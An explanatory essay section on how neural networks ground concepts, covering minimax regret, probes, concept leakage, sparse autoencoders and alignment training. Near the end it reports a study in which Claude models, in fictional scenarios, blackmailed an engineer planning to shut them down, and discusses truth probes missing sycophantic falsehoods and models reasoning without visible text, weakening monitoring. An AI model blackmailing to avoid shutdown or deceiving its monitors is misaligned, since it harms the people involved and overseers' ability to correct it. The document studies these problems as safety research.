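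Asking works only if the agent meets a situation that separates the hypotheses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how to find such situations during training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training levels separate the true goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it.

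An alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best score possible there. An adversary finds the levels where regret is highest and trains the agent on those. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary will pick levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than training on random levels but still failed in some cases.

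The proof assumes that the separating levels are available in training and that the reward there is correct. A builder could meet the first condition by planting Emerald. The second would fail if the reward came from teachers who had only grown red tomatoes and so judged ripe Emeralds to be unripe. Under that reward, a picker that leaves every ripe Emerald on the vine has no regret, so the adversary would have no incentive to show the picker any ripe Emeralds.

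## Experiments on grounding inside neural networks

Researchers could not tell from the CoinRun agent's behaviour what it was tracking until they moved the coin, and developers will not always think of the right change to test. Researchers can also look inside the network. They can watch a link between a word and a thing form during training, read concepts from the activations, or change the network and see whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

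### Words for things in the scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of children's conversations. The transcripts also contain notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave each word two tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so the book in the scene and the spoken word "book" reached the models as two unrelated numbers. They trained the models only to predict the next token, with no labels linking the paired tokens.

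The test covered 100 common nouns, with ten short contexts for each that were not in the training data. In one context, a note describes the child asking for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the spoken word "book" coming next. They then replaced "book" in the note with other nouns from the list, such as "toy", and measured the probability of "book" again.

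They used *surprisal*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. A word that the model fully expects has a surprisal of 0, and a less expected word has a higher one. If *v* is the target noun, *u* is one of the *M* = 99 other nouns, and *cₙ* is one of the *N* = 10 contexts, the *grounding information gain* is

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{u \neq v}\Big[s\big(v_{\text{spoken}} \mid c_n(u_{\text{scene}})\big) - s\big(v_{\text{spoken}} \mid c_n(v_{\text{scene}})\big)\Big]$$

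This gain is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 1% when there is a book in the scene and 0.1% when there is a toy instead. The ratio is 10, and the gain is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. By the model's probabilities, hearing "book" would be fairly strong evidence for a book over a toy. A gain of 0 would mean that the scene made no difference to the word's probability.

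The gain grew steadily during training in the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that keeps a running state as it processes text. Surprisal kept falling when the matching object was in the scene, but soon stopped falling when the wrong object was there. An older design called the LSTM showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM compressing everything it has read into a single state, so it can't look up a particular earlier item.

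A model might produce this result just by memorizing which tokens tend to occur near each other. To check, the researchers counted how often each noun's two tokens occurred in the same 512-token stretch of training text, and measured how much of the variation in gain between nouns these counts explained. In the Transformer and Mamba-2, that share rose sharply early in training, then fell while the gain continued to grow. In the LSTM, the share kept rising, although there was little gain to explain.

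So simple co-occurrence does not explain the later improvement. But the check rules out only that one statistic, and a finer one, such as how closely the spoken word follows the note, might explain more. The share could also have fallen because the model had by then seen even the rarer nouns often enough.

### Removing the heads that carry the link

Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. A Transformer moves information between tokens with components called *attention heads*. They estimated how much each head's links contributed to a prediction, and called a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30% of its contribution ran from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Most of these heads were in the middle of the 12-layer network, around layers 7 and 8.

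The researchers switched off the aggregate heads and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Training steps | Aggregate heads, on average | Surprisal, nothing removed | Random heads removed | Aggregate heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
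| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

By 20,000 steps, removing the aggregate heads raised surprisal to 5.62, compared with 4.76 when random heads were removed. If surprisal is measured with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct word was about 0.36% without the aggregate heads, compared with 0.86% without the random heads. The effect was absent at the start of training and grew with the number of aggregate heads, as one would expect if these heads had developed their function during training.

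Random heads are a fairly easy comparison, though. The researchers had picked the aggregate heads because they seemed to contribute to the prediction, so unsurprisingly, removing them did more damage. A comparison with *gather heads*, which collect information at the scene token in earlier layers, partly addresses this problem. Gather heads also met a 30% threshold, but removing them did no harm (4.69, against 4.79 for random heads), so a high score on the researchers' measure did not guarantee that a head mattered to the prediction.

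In this main experiment, the "world" is also text. The token for a book in the notes is no more connected to a physical book than the spoken token is, and Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary could link the two tokens in the same way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, or how a model connects symbols with one another.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A vision network trained without text turned each photograph into lists of numbers, which replaced the notes. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the relevant object. The gain was smaller, but it again grew during training and persisted after it stopped correlating with co-occurrence.

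After 300,000 steps, removing about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random heads raised it to 8.11, so some of the damage came from removing any heads at all. The intact model was still bad at naming what it saw, since a surprisal of 7.69 means it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 1 in 2,200. The researchers found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that answers questions about images, but did not systematically test the effect of removing them.

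The photographs connect the word to something outside language, but they do not show which property it is connected to. When the generator paints over a tomato, it removes the redness, ripeness and round shape together, so a model that used "tomato" for anything red and round would also pass the test.

### What a probe can read

The most common way to look for a concept in a network is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. If a probe can tell ripe fruit from unripe using only the tomato picker's activations, those activations must contain the information. But the probe is also trained, so part of its success may come from what it learned itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), noted that probes had earlier been described as thermometers, and compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results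 depend on both their materials and their skill.

Their remedy is a *control task*, in which the probe has to learn random labels. Suppose the picker photographs each of 50 tomatoes ten times, and an examiner tosses a coin for each tomato and labels all its photographs "heads" or "tails". The probe trains on some of the photographs and predicts the labels of the rest. If it gets 95% right for ripeness and 90% right for the coin tosses, it may just have learned to recognize individual tomatoes. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*, here 5 percentage points. Scores of 95% and 52% would be much better evidence that the activations represent ripeness. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe has used the property or something incidental.

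Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that identified parts of speech with about 94% accuracy and also learned random labels for words with 74% accuracy. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The measure is based on the assumption that only the probe can learn a random label. But the network's activations normally identify the word being processed, and each word had one fixed label, so the network supplied much of the information needed for the control task.

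A control works best when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help it recover an answer when copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe trained to predict which states help could score well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

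Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and a network may carry information it never uses. The picker's activations might distinguish Emerald plants from red varieties by leaf shape while its decisions depend on colour alone. To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers have to intervene, as Wu and colleagues did with attention heads, and see whether its behaviour changes. The damage from removing random heads in their image experiment shows why an intervention also needs a control.

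### Probes for truth in new settings

A probe that works on one kind of statement can also fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On simple factual statements, the probes were almost perfectly accurate from the fourth layer of the network onwards. When statements of the same kind contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 rated almost all the true ones as false and almost all the false ones as true.

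A probe that tracked whether two things go together would behave this way, accepting both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In plain statements, those without "not", the two things go together exactly when the statement is true. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, and accuracy on the plain statements doesn't show which layer to choose.

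*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results from probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of material it was trained on, meaning it had more than a 95% chance of rating a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they transferred to only some of the existing honesty tests, in which the model itself produces the honest or dishonest text.

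A probe trained on all the material did well in every setting. So the network contains a direction that works across these settings, but training a probe on one narrow kind of example may not find it. This resembles the CoinRun result, where a few levels with the coin in an unusual place were enough to correct most of the agent's mistake.

The study also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Probes transferred much better between ordinary and sycophantic falsehoods before that training than after it, when the models represented the two along more separate directions. A probe for lying trained on factual errors could therefore miss the sycophantic falsehoods that human feedback tends to encourage.

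*DRIFT* (2026) presents a detector that predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful. The researchers trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on the others, keeping the layer fixed so that they could not choose one to suit the new questions. It mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 from the question and answer together. These scores are well above guessing, but a score of 0.75 means that the detector ranks a false answer above a true one a quarter of the time.

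*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models also performed poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns. A probe that developers have tested only on short, single questions may be unreliable in much of a chatbot's ordinary work.

### What leaks through a named concept

Engineers can build a network that must base its answers on named concepts, instead of searching for concepts after training. Concept bottleneck models, which noisy labels can damage, work this way. Even when such a model predicts its concepts accurately, their values can encode information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call *leakage*.

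Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose the picker has to guess a tomato's variety from a single concept, "ripe". If ripeness is equally common in every variety, the concept should not help. But training could lead the network to give ripe red tomatoes a score of 0.91 and ripe Emeralds a score of 0.93. A person would correctly read both scores as "ripe", but the next layer could use the small difference between them to identify the variety.

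A model's concept scores can contain information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes predicting whether handwritten digits are odd or even from the concepts "4" and "5", using only images that contain neither digit. The true concept values are always "no", so they can't help predict the answer, but a model's graded scores still can. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a similar test with made-up data. A model with irrelevant concepts reached high accuracy, but rounding each score to yes or no reduced it to about 50%, the level of guessing. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that had to classify people as male or female stored the name of a basketball team in its concept "young".

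One measure of leakage compares what a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the answer *y* with what the true concept *c* reveals:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, as in Armstrong's criterion. In the tomato example with two equally common varieties, true ripeness contains 0 bits of information about the variety. If the network's score contains the full 1 bit, the leakage is 1.

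*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied this and other measures to six types of concept bottleneck model. Its clearest evidence comes from a set of photographs with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all object parts. *Hard* models reduce each concept to yes or no, and *soft* models pass on richer values.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy on concepts | Accuracy on the final answer |
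|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 100% | about 12% |
| Hard models | 98% | 9–10% |
| Soft models | 98–99% | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network with no concepts | – | 77% |

Someone who knew the true value of every concept could name the right class only about 12% of the time, but the soft models did so more than 70% of the time. Nearly all their success must have come from information that the concept names do not describe. This can't be detected from their concept accuracy, because the hard models scored almost the same.

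The formula measured almost no leakage in the hard models. But it measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information found only in combinations of concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls* had warned that rounding might not always be enough to prevent leakage.

A model can also have a low leakage score because its answers do not depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found the least leakage, 0.0017, in one called ECBM. The researchers explain that ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

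Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because people rarely list every concept a task needs. If the list omits "scales", for instance, a model confined to it will struggle to recognize reptiles. He proposes judging a model by whether its answers improve as people replace its predicted concepts with the true ones, and training it to do well when every concept has been replaced. He says a model can pass this test and still leak.

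That is a good argument about usefulness, and the test also checks that the model uses its concepts at all. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know what a concept refers to. If the "ripe" score also encodes the variety, someone who reads it only as a measure of ripeness misses part of how the network uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but points out that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions.

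### Birds with the wrong feathers

Like a ripe Emerald, a picture that breaks a familiar pattern can separate concepts that normally go together. Alshami and colleagues used one such test, called SUB, which consists of artificial images of birds in which one of a species' attributes has been replaced with another. A model that detects a bird's attributes should detect both the new attribute and the absence of the old one, while a model that infers the usual attributes from the species will miss both.

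The six models had learned from ordinary photographs of birds, and five of them identified concepts in such photographs with 95% or 96% accuracy. On the altered images, they detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the absence of the old one 50% to 61% of the time. Models that did better at one of these tasks often did worse at the other. Alshami and colleagues conclude, like the creators of the test, that such models tend to memorize a list of attributes for each species. In that case, the concept "grey back" would represent the bird's species rather than the color of its back.

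The researchers also checked where in the image the evidence for each concept came from. They estimated how much each region contributed to a prediction, then measured the share that fell on the right part of the object. With the most common estimation method, this share was 26% to 40% for the birds and about 6% or 7% for another set of photographs with small parts. The figures depend heavily on the method, and a second one gave 53% to 68% for the same birds. Any method that blurs its estimate over a wider area will also give small parts low scores. The test with altered birds is stronger evidence because it checks the model's answers directly.

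### Labels for features nobody named

Most networks have no named concepts, so researchers have tried to extract them with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a much longer list of *features* *h*, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, in which x̂ is the rebuilt list:

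$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second adds up the strengths of the active features and so favours descriptions that use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, such as a place or a mood.

The features come without names, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard way of naming them. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the description's score is the share of correct predictions.

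Language models seem adequate for judging feature labels. *C²R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge labels on 15 new samples per feature, and the model's verdicts matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. But people can be wrong about a label too. If a feature responds to redness but is labeled "ripe tomatoes", both people and models will predict its response correctly on passages where ripe tomatoes are red.

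The training objective also produces a subtler error. *DECODE* (2026) describes *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one feature for "ripe" and another for "cherry tomato", and every cherry tomato in its data is ripe. Representing a cherry tomato with both features, each at strength 1, adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the "cherry tomato" feature absorbs the direction for "ripe", it can represent the tomato alone at strength √2, which adds only about 1.4. Training therefore favours a "ripe" feature that does not activate for cherry tomatoes.

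Testing features one at a time tends to miss this, because the "ripe" feature looks sensible whenever it is active. Even if all 15 test samples were about ripe tomatoes, and 2% of such samples were exceptions, about three tests in four would include no exceptions. Another approach is to generate new examples that fit the feature's label and check whether they activate the feature. This is better suited to finding exceptions, but only if the generated examples include cherry tomatoes.

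In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from the image networks DINOv2 and CLIP to concepts that people had marked in images, instead of using written labels. They then tested the matches on pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one attribute. A feature that represents that attribute should respond differently to the two images. Making the list of features longer could make them respond less reliably to the right change, and lists of moderate length worked best. Earlier tests on language models, which used automatic scores, had suggested that longer lists give more interpretable features. Both findings may be right, since they concern different kinds of network, but a feature can also be easier to describe without following the described attribute more closely.

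Different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same features. Alshami and colleagues measured whether each feature had one meaning or several. When they used a language model to describe the image regions that most activated each feature, two of the newest methods ranked among the worst, with many meanings per feature. When they instead grouped the regions by visual similarity, most features appeared to have a single meaning, which agreed with earlier studies of how people saw them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also attributes most of the variation in automatic label scores to choices in the labelling procedure. A label with a high score therefore still needs to be tested on cases that could prove it wrong before it is relied on.

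### Concepts taught as conduct

Developers also try to teach models concepts such as honesty or acceptable behaviour, mostly by training them on examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They placed the model in fictional scenarios where it had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three kinds of scenario.

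The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resists a temptation to misbehave. They then tried versions in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons. Finally, they used conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. They measured the amount of training data in tokens.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
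|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although its examples looked much less like the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct, where training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

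A model trained to refuse blackmail may have learned only to refuse in similar stories. That rule fits the examples as well as any broader idea of good conduct. Reasons help to distinguish the two, because an explanation such as "this would deceive the people I work for" also applies to situations without blackmail. But giving advice was not enough by itself. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Because Claude did the rewriting, the training could pass on any mistakes in its interpretation of the constitution.

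In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this material was also unlike the test. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open questions more in line with it and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize the text.

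Some of what the models learned still depended on the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

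Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that broader transfer is possible, but evidently it is not yet the normal result.

Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who rely on reading that reasoning may therefore miss more of what a model is doing, and his team is putting more effort into monitoring activations directly. Such monitors will have to work in situations their builders did not train them on, where the truth probes were least reliable.
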